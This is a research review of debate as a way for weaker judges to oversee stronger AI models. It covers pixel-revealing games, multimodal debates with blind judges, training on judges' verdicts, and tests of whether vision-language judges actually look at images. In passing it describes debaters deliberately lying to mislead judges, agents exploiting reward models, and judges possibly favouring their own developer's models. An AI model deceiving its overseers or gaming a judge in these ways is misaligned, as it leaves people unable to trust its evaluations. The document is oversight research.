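The main result is the rise from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% in a debate with commitment. The two tests are equally strict in one respect, because the true digit has to beat all nine others in both. With random pixels, the judge chooses among ten digits and is right only when the true digit outscores the rest. In a debate, the judge chooses between only two digits, but the honest agent has to beat all nine lies to win an image. The honest agent's advantage is that it can choose different pixels for each lie. Against a 6, it shows the top right of the 5, and against a 3 it can show the short upright stroke on the left.

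Commitment greatly improved the judge's accuracy. With four pixels, debate without commitment added 11.5 points, and commitment added another 25.5. When the honest agent moved first without commitment, the judge's accuracy was less than three points higher than with random pixels. When people judge media, the equivalent might be to require each assistant to name the exact flaw it alleges before it shows any evidence.

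Moving second helped the honest agent much more without commitment, by 14 to 17 points compared with about three points with commitment. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analysed a mathematical model based on the pixel game and concluded that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if swapping the order of moves changes the result a lot. Developers could test for this by swapping the order, even when they have no ground truth.

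The experiment has no consultancy condition, in which a single agent chooses all the pixels the judge sees. The judge would presumably be more accurate with an honest agent alone than with a debate, and much less accurate with a liar alone. The experiment shows that debate beats random pixels, but random pixels aren't a realistic way to help an evaluator. It doesn't show how much an opponent adds to an assistant that is usually honest.

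### How true pixels can mislead

The honest agent has an advantage because every pixel comes from a real image of the digit it names. To make a 5 look like a 6, the liar can use only the parts that the two digits share. OpenAI says more generally that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

Even so, the liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games with commitment. Its successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, so the pixels of a 5 also fit an 8. The honest player's best reply would be to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allow only nonzero pixels. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. Evaluators of generated images have a similar problem,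 because they can spot a sixth finger in one small region but have to see the whole hand to confirm that it is normal.

Selection can mislead a judge even without this restriction. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge reasons perfectly about each fact but ignores that the agents chose which facts to reveal. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence and each agent can reveal $N$ of them, the judge's final belief that an answer is right, in log-odds, is

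$$\beta = p_0 + E_N^{+} - E_N^{-}$$

Here $p_0$ is the judge's starting belief, $E_N^{+}$ is the total strength of the $N$ best pieces of evidence for the answer, and $E_N^{-}$ is the total for the $N$ best pieces against it. Suppose a real video contains twenty weak signs that it is real, with strength 0.5 each, and three stronger signs that it is fake, with strength 1 each. A judge who started with no opinion and saw everything would reach $10 - 3 = 7$, or 99.9% confidence that the video is real. If each agent can reveal only three signs, the judge reaches $1.5 - 3 = -1.5$, or 18%, even though neither agent has said anything false.

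Longer debates help because, in this model, the truth wins if one agent has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact on its own. With even one turn too few, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose an image passes inspection only if five details are all correct, and the judge thinks each has an even chance of being correct. If all five are correct but an honest agent has only three turns, it can confirm three of them, which leaves the judge only 25% confident in the image. The opponent only has to avoid revealing the other two. It can also stall by revealing something that looks suspicious, which forces the honest agent to use a turn explaining it.

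### Cat or dog?

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version with words. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge, also a person, sees only a blank background on which the debaters draw rectangles. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel of the photograph during the game, and that pixel is always genuine.

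In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob says it's a blade of grass next to a dog. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it. Each debater can reveal only one pixel, but the judge can still learn about others. If Alice lies about the colour of any pixel, Bob can reveal it to expose her, so if he doesn't, the judge can take her claim as true.

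OpenAI staff found that the honest player usually won, but they played informally and published no results. They also usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly. Some of the honest player's advantage may therefore come from this human difficulty, which a model might not have, especially if it could generate a picture of a dog and describe that instead.

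Revealing a pixel also settles only its colour. If both players agree that a patch is brown, but one calls it a dog's ear and the other a cat's collar, revealing the patch won't help. They have to find a fact they disagree about, and the judge has to know enough about cats and dogs to see why it matters.

### Verified quotations and video frames

An exact quotation is the closest thing in text to a pixel that can't be faked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) gave its judges the same instruction. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges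 were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. This is good evidence that debate can help people when they can't see the material and a program checks the evidence.

But evaluators of media can usually see the whole image or video, and debate seems to be less reliable when the judge can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested model judges on programming and logic tasks where they could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores over consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion without checking it.

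Checking where evidence comes from also doesn't show what it means. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models debate whether YouTube videos were scams. The judge, also a model, saw twelve frames and the accompanying text. A program checked that every quotation matched its source and that every cited frame existed. In the debate over a video called "Is Bitconnect a scam?", the defence cited the title as a sign that the video was an investigation, while the prosecution cited the description, which invited viewers to join through the creator's link. All 12 citations passed the check, although only the prosecution was right.

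Wang and colleagues tested how often misleading arguments built from genuine evidence change a judge's correct verdict. The most easily misled judge, a small model called GLM-4.1V, changed 57.6% of its correct verdicts after reading only an argument for the wrong side, but 10.5% after reading both sides. Large commercial models rarely changed a correct verdict in either case, so reading the opponent's reply helped them little.

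### What carries over to photographs and videos

The pixel experiment shows that an honest agent can beat an equally strong liar when the judge sees only genuine evidence. Judging written arguments about a photograph or video differs from this in several ways.

The judge in the experiment was a network that scored pixels, so it couldn't be swayed by a confident tone as people can. Irving and colleagues also worry that people may judge arguments by what they already believe. When Jain and colleagues gave fact-checkers written arguments for both sides of a claim, accuracy didn't improve, although the model that wrote the arguments hadn't been trained to debate. The agents in the pixel game could also consult the judge freely, up to 1.6 million times for one image in the version with commitment. A person couldn't answer that many queries, so developers would have to train the agents against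 a reward model, which the agents could learn to exploit.

A program can check much less of a debate when agents argue in words. It can confirm that a crop comes from the fourteenth second of a video, but not that the shadow in it falls the wrong way. Many video flaws, such as a cup that slowly changes shape, don't appear in any single frame, so an agent would have to show a sequence and explain what is wrong.

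The task was also one that people can do at a glance, and it was hard only because the researchers hid most of the image from the judge. The agents knew more than the judge but didn't need to understand more. Someone evaluating a generated video, by contrast, can see every pixel and still miss a flaw. Hiding the image, as researchers have also done in text debates about images, lets them measure how well a debate conveys information to the judge. It doesn't test whether an evaluator who is looking at a flaw will recognise it once an agent points it out.

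## Questions about images: debate before a judge who cannot see them

When models debate a question about a chart or a photograph, they argue mostly in words, and experimenters must choose whether to show the judge the image too. The judge saw it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, but not in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025). The judges in both experiments were all models, so neither experiment tested whether debate helps people.

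### A judge who sees what the debaters see

The Google DeepMind study compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, sampling 128 questions from each. The image questions came from MMMU, a collection of college-level questions about diagrams, paintings, graphs and other pictures. For each question, the judge chose between the right answer and a random wrong one. In a debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. The judge also answered the questions without help.

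The study is about weak judges, but it had no weak judge for the image questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model in the study that could read images, so it had to be both debater and judge, and as judge it was given the same images as the debaters.

According to the main text, the judge was significantly less accurate with consultancy than with debate or no help, although an appendix seems to contradict the comparison with debate. The judge's accuracy with debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy with no help (p = 0.11).

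Debate helped more on text tasks in which only the debaters could read the source article. Every judge except the weakest did better on these tasks with debate than when answering directly, though a judge who read the article did better still. Results were mixed on text tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate after a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Debate may therefore have shown no clear benefit on images because the judge already had everything the debaters had, and not because the tasks involved images.

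The researchers also had the model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a developer would use it. On the image questions, it chose correctly 71% of the time. A judge who heard only this model usually agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at catching wrong choices but worse at accepting right ones, and on image questions the two effects roughly cancelled out. A developer might still prefer an opponent, because approving wrong answers during training teaches the model to repeat them.

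### Two descriptions and two rounds

Adhikari and Lapata used four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. For each of the six possible pairs, they kept only the questions that the two models answered differently. Each model then defended its own answer, so neither had to argue for something it had rejected. A debate works like this:

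1. Each debater writes a detailed description of the image.
2. In the first round, each lists what it can see that bears on the question, such as the colour, size and position of objects, and uses these observations to argue for its answer.
3. In the second round, each identifies where it disagrees with its opponent and argues against those points.
4. A text-only judge reads the question, the descriptions and the arguments. It rates every observation from 1 to 3 for relevance, plausibility and detail, and keeps those with top marks. It then checks whether they fit the same debater's description.
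5. The judge chooses an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it can reject both debaters' answers and pick another.

In consultancy, one model describes the image and argues for its own answer over two rounds, while the judge asks it questions.

The questions came from three datasets. MME has 2,374 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows Python code. The researchers also used 847 multiple-choice questions from MMMU and 540 questions from MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about graphs, shapes and other images.

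The paper describes a weaker model supervising stronger ones, but the judge was weaker only in that it couldn't see the image. It had 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as each debater, and its developers had trained it to reason by imitating a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. A person judging a model that is better at everything would be in a much worse position.

### How much did the debates add?

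The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions. The first column of figures is the model's own accuracy, and the others are the judge's accuracy in the consultancies and debates involving that model.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate over model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 28.6 points |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 points |
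| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 13.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 5.5 points |

The gain is smaller for better models, mainly because they start with higher accuracy. Each debate involves two models and counts towards both their rows, which helps explain why the debate column hardly varies. Suppose a weak model is right in 30 out of 100 yes-or-no disputes, so its opponent is right in the other 70. A judge that always believed the opponent would beat the weak model by 40 points without improving on the opponent.

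A fairer test compares debate with the better of the two debaters. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest overall score on all three datasets, so its row gives the best estimate. Debate was 5.5 points more accurate than always believing Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.6 points more accurate than consultancy with Qwen2.5-VL. Hearing from a weaker opponent seems to have helped the judge very little, as with the weaker critics in the text experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

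The paper's other figures allow a rough check on MME. In a yes-or-no dispute, exactly one debater is right. If two models with overall accuracies $a_1 > a_2$ disagree on $d$ of $N$ questions, the better model is right in

$$\frac{d + N(a_1 - a_2)}{2}$$

of those disputes. Over all six pairs, this comes to about 62%. Someone who knew only which model had the better overall score could therefore settle 62% of the MME disputes correctly without holding a debate. Debate's averages across the three datasets are slightly lower than this, although the multiple-choice questions, where both debaters can be wrong, pull those averages down.

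Adhikari and Lapata found that pairs of very unequal models did worse, both in debate and in consultancy. Their example is Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME, where they scored 70.1% and 82.9% overall. Adhikari and Lapata don't explain the result, but the formula suggests a reason. When one model is much better, it is right in most of the disputes, so a judge that can't see the image will usually be wrong when it sides with the weaker one. The judge would need very strong evidence to side with Molmo-O, and a written argument about a picture it can't see rarely provides that.

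### Winning as often as being right

For each model, Adhikari and Lapata also compared how often it persuaded the judge and how often it was right. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, the two rates were close, which the paper treats as nearly ideal.

This is a real advantage over consultancy, but it doesn't show that the judge believed the right model on any particular question. Suppose a debater is right with probability $a$ and wins with probability $w$, and that its wins have nothing to do with which questions it got right. On yes-or-no questions, the judge's accuracy is then

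$$aw + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If both rates are 70%, the judge is right 58% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time by always believing this debater. A judge could produce the matching rates just by noticing which model generally argues better.

The experiment also doesn't show how well the judge would have done without the debate. One MMMU question asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. A model that knows saccharin's formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that the answer is four without seeing the picture. The paper reports that the judge added significant value on MMMU, but some of it may have come from what the judge already knew. The researchers could have tested this by giving the judge the question alone, and the question with the two descriptions but no arguments.

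### What the judge cannot check

Khan and colleagues' debaters could use verified quotations, but here the judge has no way to check a debater's claims against the image. The judge can check only whether each debater's claims are plausible and consistent with each other.

This can go badly, as it did in one published debate about a map on which darker states had more hospital beds per million people. The two Molmo models disagreed about how Georgia compared with New Jersey. In the first round, Molmo-O wrote that Georgia was darker and Molmo-D wrote that New Jersey was. In the second round, they swapped claims about which state was darker, but neither changed its answer. The judge is instructed to mark down a debater that contradicts itself, but that doesn't help when both do. In the pixel game, one genuine pixel from each state would probably have resolved the disagreement.

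The judge also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the picture. In one published verdict, it had to decide whether an image had fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counted two grey cars and one minivan, then concluded that there were fewer cars. The judge didn't mention that the count contradicted the conclusion. It ruled against this debater partly because the debater's description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky. It then accepted the opponent's argument, saying it had top marks throughout, although it had just given that argument a middling score for plausibility.

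A debater that is wrong but consistent is harder to catch. If a model misreads a 3 as an 8 on a chart, it may use the 8 in both its description and its argument, so the judge has no reason to doubt the number. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that aren't there. They suggest that future judges could have partial access to the image.

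Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *AIM*, tested a related idea by letting debating models send each other pieces of the original material. On questions about photographs, the models were right 68.9% of the time when they exchanged only text, 71.2% when they exchanged only cropped regions, and 77.6% when they exchanged both. Sending a region's coordinates without the crop made accuracy much worse, so the models benefited from the picture itself and not just from knowing where to look.

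The gains were smaller for other media. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 50.9% on sound questions when models also exchanged audio segments, and from 72.4% to 76.4% on video questions when they exchanged clips. The video debates also required more than twice as much text and video processing. These models were working together to answer a question, and Fan and colleagues did not test whether a crop would help a judge who couldn't see the rest of the image. That would be a reasonable next experiment, because the crop would at least let the judge confirm that a state on a map is dark red.

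### Mistakes that nobody debates

Adhikari and Lapata's debaters argue only when they disagree, so if both make the same mistake, the judge never considers the question.

The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but its figures for MME allow an estimate. The four models got about 590 of the 2,374 questions wrong on average, so a typical pair made about 1,180 errors between them. The pair disagreed on about 680 questions, with one model wrong each time. The other 500 errors came from questions that both models got wrong, so they gave the same wrong answer to about 250 questions, or roughly one in seven of those on which they agreed.

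If the judge settled 60% of the disputes correctly, it would get about 270 wrong. The mistakes that were never debated would then be nearly as common as the misjudged ones, and neither more debate nor a better judge would correct them. When someone evaluates a generated picture, a sixth finger that both assistants missed would be a mistake of this kind.

Agreement can also spread during a discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for debate on text and images, found that debate works better in some settings than others and that models can reinforce each other's mistakes, a problem the paper calls "collective delusion".

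Assigning opposite answers, as the Google DeepMind researchers did, ensures that a model challenges every answer. But it forces a model to argue for an answer that there may be good reason to reject, and on a question with five options the experimenter has to choose which wrong answer the model defends. A developer could use both methods, letting models argue for their own answers when they disagree and assigning an opponent on a random sample of questions where they agree.

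### Training models on the verdicts

The judge's verdicts can also be used to train models without human labels. Adhikari and Lapata had a language model rewrite each verdict as an explanation, worded as if the writer had seen the image. They fine-tuned two models on these explanations: LLaVA-OneVision, which had taken part in the debates, and the older LLaVA-1.5, which hadn't. They tested each model on a dataset left out of its training.

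| Average accuracy on the three datasets | Before training | After consultancy explanations | After debate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

LLaVA-OneVision improved by 7.5 points on MME but by only 0.9 on MathVista. Its gain on MMMU is 6.3 points in the paper's text but 4.7 points in the paper's table (from 46.4% to 51.1%).

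This result is surprising because about 40% of the debate verdicts were wrong and the researchers didn't remove them. The models may have learned to reason in steps before answering, which could help even if some of the example answers are wrong. They may also have benefited from copying a larger model, since the 32-billion-parameter judge's model family supplied both the verdicts and the rewritten explanations. But the same model wrote the consultancy explanations, which helped much less, so the debates seem to have contributed too.

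But consultancy has another disadvantage as a source of training data. Each disputed question produced two consultancies, one with each model, and an easily persuaded judge will often accept both answers, so the training data would contain contradictory explanations of the same picture. Debate avoids this problem because it gives one verdict per dispute, even when that verdict is no better than a guess.

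The method also carries a risk that accuracy scores may not reveal. The writer of the explanations never saw the images and relied on claims that nobody checked. A model trained on enough of these explanations might learn to describe details that support its answer, whether or not they are in the image.

### Earlier debates about images

Adhikari and Lapata were not the first to investigate debate in multimodal settings, although they write that, to the best of their knowledge, they were. The Google DeepMind study included debates about MMMU questions in 2024, and OpenAI's informal cat-or-dog game dates from 2018.

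In *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) had one model argue that a meme was harmful and another argue that it was harmless. The judge, also a model, saw the meme as well as the arguments. They assigned the sides partly because a model asked directly whether a meme is harmful might miss its cultural meaning. In one example, a model mistook an offensive comparison between Jesus and scarecrows for a playful one.

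*MAD-Sherlock* (Lakara, Channing and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested a judge that could not see the image. Models debated whether a genuine news photograph had a misleading caption, and in one version the judge read only the transcript. That judge was right 66.7% of the time, the lowest accuracy of the designs compared. Models that discussed the photograph without a judge, and could change their answers, reached 77.1% without searching the web.

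In the version that hid the photograph from the judge, the debaters also had to stick to fixed positions. Lakara and colleagues think this confused them, so the hidden photograph may not have caused the poor result. If the fixed positions were the cause, the result supports Adhikari and Lapata's decision to let models defend their own answers. The new parts of the later paper seem to be the combination of that rule with a blind judge, and the training on the judge's verdicts.

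Much of the other work uses debate to make models more accurate, so it does not need to hide the image from the judge. For example, *iMAD* (2025) gives its judge the image and tells the judge to check the arguments against it. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) combines models that read images with models that read only text, and reports accuracy 2 to 7% higher than earlier debate methods.

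Seeing the image can also help a model judge when there is no debate. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared model judges with people's ratings and found that judges with the image did better than text-only ones. A developer would therefore withhold the image from a judge mainly to imitate a supervisor who can't follow what the model sees. A separate problem is that a judge may not use the image it is given.

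### Would people judge these debates better?

Lakara and colleagues tested their system on people, but did not test the debate itself. Thirty volunteers each judged ten captioned news photographs, read the system's final explanation and verdict, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.7%, while the system alone was right on eight of the ten. As in most of the experiments with detectors, there was uplift without complementarity, since the system made people more accurate but they did not outperform the system alone.

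The volunteers also followed the system when it was wrong. It falsely labelled one genuine caption as misinformation, and half of the volunteers switched from the right answer to the wrong one. When it missed a misleading caption, six switched. (The paper gives this as 5% of participants, but six out of 30 is 20%.) With only one example of each mistake, these rates are very uncertain.

The volunteers could see the photographs but couldn't use the internet, whereas the system had searched for web pages containing each photograph. The volunteers may have benefited more from this background information than from any reasoning in the debate. In a test without people, a single model with web search was right 86.0% of the time, and adding debate raised this to 90.8%.

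*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges, but on text rather than images. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers led about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

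The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these changes suggest. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. If the groups had 92 and 80 people, as the percentages imply, the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Guessing between two statements would also give 50%, and 57.6% is not far above that.

The same experiment gives a reason not to substitute model judges for people. When the researchers gave models no prior belief to adopt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall was not quite statistically significant. If two capable models can respond to debates in opposite ways, the accuracy of Adhikari and Lapata's judge is a poor guide to how well a person would do judging the same debates.

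## Do vision-language judges look at the image?

A model can approve a caption because it is detailed and well written, without using the image. An evaluator who trusts such a model as an assistant learns something about the prose but nothing about the image. Visual grounding is the extent to which a verdict depends on what the image shows rather than on the text alone. Researchers have measured it in model judges working without a human evaluator.

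A judge's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show whether it looks at the image. In a typical benchmark, the judge picks the better of two answers about an image, and the answer that fits the image is usually also the more fluent one, so a judge could do well just by reading the answers. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) cites experiments by Zou and colleagues in which judges favoured the more informative of two answers even when it contradicted the image. Showing the judges the image raised their accuracy by less than 5% on one benchmark, VL-RewardBench. For example, a judge with this bias would prefer the caption "a brown spaniel chasing a red ball along a beach at low tide" to "a dog on a beach" even if the ball in the image were blue.

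### Changing the picture and keeping the text

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges by editing the image while the text stayed the same. With a bar chart, the test works like this:

1. The researchers start with a chart, a question and a correct piece of reasoning. The chart shows that a shop sold 60 bicycles in May, and the reasoning reads off 60.
2. They make a second version of the reasoning with one false visual claim. It gives the figure for May as 40 and otherwise reads just as smoothly.
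3. The judge scores both versions against the original chart. If it reads the chart, it should score the correct version higher.
4. The researchers redraw the bar for May at 40, which makes the false version true. The judge scores that version again and should now accept it.
5. They also re-encode the original chart without changing its content, which should leave the verdict alone.

The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the share of verdicts that change after the meaningful edit minus the share that change after the harmless one:

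$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

The subtraction removes changes caused by an unstable judge. A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one that always follows them correctly scores 1. A judge that accepted every false text and rejected every true one would also score 1, so the score measures whether a judge uses the image, not how accurate it is.

A judge can get a low score because it never looks at the chart, or because it reads the original chart well but fails to act on the redrawn bar. Khanbayov and Kurban distinguish these cases using the comparison in the third step, which gives the detection rate, or how often the judge scores the correct text above the false one on the unedited image. If both texts are equally plausible, a judge that can't see the chart will detect the error at most half the time.

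The two measurements also give an estimate of how many edits the judge missed. On the unedited chart, a judge should prefer the correct text only when it has read the bar correctly, so the detection rate equals the share of original images that it reads correctly. After the edit, its verdict on the false text should change only when it reads the new value correctly, so $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ equals the share of edited images that it reads correctly. The difference between the two is

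$$\text{missed edits} = \text{detection rate} - \text{VGS} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest of the nine judges, had an average detection rate of 0.87 and a grounding score of 0.70. The paper's averages imply that the harmless edit changed about 3% of its verdicts. The net share of edits it missed is therefore 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14, meaning that it read 87% of the original images correctly but only 73% of the edited ones. The true share of missed edits could be higher, because each item that the judge misread before the edit and read correctly afterwards cancels out one that it missed.

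| Judge | Detection rate | Grounding score | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

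The other eight judges are at least a generation behind the best current models, so the table is a poor guide to how well a new assistant would do. Each figure is also an unweighted average over four sets of items: 100 charts from ChartQA, 104 items from HallusionBench (a test of whether models report things that aren't in an image), 16 bar charts from MathVista and 22 maps from ScienceQA. Each small set therefore counts as much as a large one.

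### Where the formula breaks down

The formula requires the correct and false texts to be equally believable to a judge that can't see the image, which was hard to arrange. In the ScienceQA items, a map highlights one US state and the question asks for its capital. The first version of the reasoning named the state, so a judge that knew the state capitals could catch a wrong one without the map. The researchers removed the name from the reasoning, but the question still contained it. After they fixed that, a judge could still spot the wrong capital because it was rarely among the question's four options. Fixing this last problem cut the set from 48 items to 22. Even then, one judge detected the error 64% of the time without the map, although with so few items this could be luck.

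Another requirement is that a judge never misreads the original image as showing the injected false value. If the question is whether one bar is taller than another, there are only two possible readings, so every misreading matches the injected value. HallusionBench and MathVista both have this problem, and about two thirds of Gemini-3.5-Flash's 0.14 comes from HallusionBench.

This matters little for Gemini-3.5-Flash. It detected 94% of the errors on HallusionBench, so it misread at most a few original images, and the share of edits it missed must be between 0.33 and 0.45 instead of exactly 0.39. For weaker judges, the formula can give an impossible answer. LLaVA-OneVision detected 56% of the errors, which implies that it misread the original image as showing the false value in the other 44% of cases. Its verdict changed after only 16% of the edits, so it must have read at least 28% of the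 edited images correctly. The share of edits it missed can be at most 0.28, but the formula gives 0.40.

The paper combines ChartQA with HallusionBench in its main summary figures. It reports a median of 0.31 for missed edits across judges and estimates that the median judge acts on barely half of the edits it could otherwise read. On ChartQA alone, where the formula is valid, the median for missed edits is 0.15, but the typical judge still acts on only 60% of the edits it could read.

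The formula also assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the text. This assumption failed for three of four judges on MathVista. They scored correct reasoning about 7 to 9 out of 10 when it ended in "yes", but only about 3 to 5 when equally correct reasoning ended in "no".

Llama-3.2-Vision had a different problem. On the maps, it scored the correct text above the false one every time, yet its grounding score was 0, which implies that it missed every edit. Its scores shifted by 1.7 points on average after the edits but rarely crossed the line between accepting and rejecting. The detection rate compares raw scores, while the grounding score counts only changed verdicts, so an edit can change a judge's score and still be counted as missed. This may also explain some of the gap between the two measures on the other sets.

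Judges may also miss edits that they can see. Khanbayov and Kurban leave open whether judges fail to perceive the change or perceive it but still answer from their expectations. If visibility were the problem, judges should follow large edits more often than small ones. They tested this with 511 edited charts and four judges. Three judges showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed a barely detectable one.

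### Reading a low grounding score

Khanbayov and Kurban warn that a low grounding score could lead a developer to discard a judge that does look at images. They count a false alarm when a judge's grounding score on a set is below 0.20 but it detects more than half of the errors, which happened in 6 of the 36 combinations of judge and set. But the paper gives no margins of error for the detection rates, and four of the six (51%, 56%, 56% and 58%) are close enough to half that they could have exceeded it by chance. The two convincing cases are Llama-3.2-Vision on the maps and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 on HallusionBench, where it detected 71% of the errors.

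The recommendation to report both numbers still makes sense, because the detection rate is measured without edited images, on the kind of input a judge will receive in use. The grounding score was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of the 36 combinations. Before testing a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers predicted in writing that it would show the same pattern, and it did on all four sets.

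Neither measure seems to predict which judge will make good choices. When eight of the judges were asked to pick the best of several candidate answers about a chart, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 chose a visually wrong one 11% of the time and VisualPRM-8B did so 42% of the time, even though VisualPRM-8B had done far better on both measures. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 detected only 21% of the errors on charts, probably because it often gave both texts the same score. Such ties may do little harm when it has to pick a winner from a larger group.

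A simpler test is to blank out the image and count how many verdicts change, but this can mislead. The four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank, but only 57% when it was swapped for one from a different item. They seem to respond partly to whether there is a picture at all, so such a judge could pass the blank-image test while making little use of what the picture shows.

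### How often model judges agree with people

A judge that uses the image can still misjudge it. Khanbayov and Kurban cite results from Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judging text and images, on which the strongest model scored 75 to 80% and people scored over 90%. *Modality Maturity Index* compares a Gemini 3 Flash judge with human annotators across media. The judge and the annotators each decided whether 1,499 outputs were correct. Scott's pi, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement by chance.

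| Output | Raw agreement | Scott's pi | Number judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 | 281 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 | 284 |
| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 | 519 |
| Image | 66.5% | 0.28 | 415 |
| All | 70.8% | 0.41 | 1,499 |

Images have the lowest agreement both before and after the correction. Video has the highest raw agreement but drops below audio and text after the correction. The judge and the people had slightly different tasks, because the judge worked through a checklist for each output and the people gave an overall verdict without one. An output had to satisfy every item on its checklist to count as correct, although a looser rule raised overall agreement only to 73.2%.

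The judge was a Gemini model, so it may have favoured the many outputs that came from Google's models. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) reports a small experiment that hints at the same problem. A Gemini-3-pro judge and three people scored three models' answers from 0 to 5, on questions covering text, sound, images and AI-generated video. The table shows the judge's average score minus the people's average score.

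| Model that answered | Text | Audio | Video | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.54 | +0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.37 |

Shih and colleagues conclude that the judge is slightly stricter than people. That fits most of the results for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, but the judge was more generous than people to the Gemini model in all four media. This could be favouritism, or the judge may spread its scores more widely than people do, which would raise the Gemini model's scores because it gave the best answers in every medium. Having judges from several companies score the same answers could separate the two explanations.

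The judge ranked the three models in the same order as the people's averages, but this is weak evidence that it used the images and recordings. It was given the correct answers, so it could often mark an answer by comparing two pieces of text. The paper also used only 50 questions for each medium other than text, and it compares averages, which can match even if the judge and the people marked individual answers differently.

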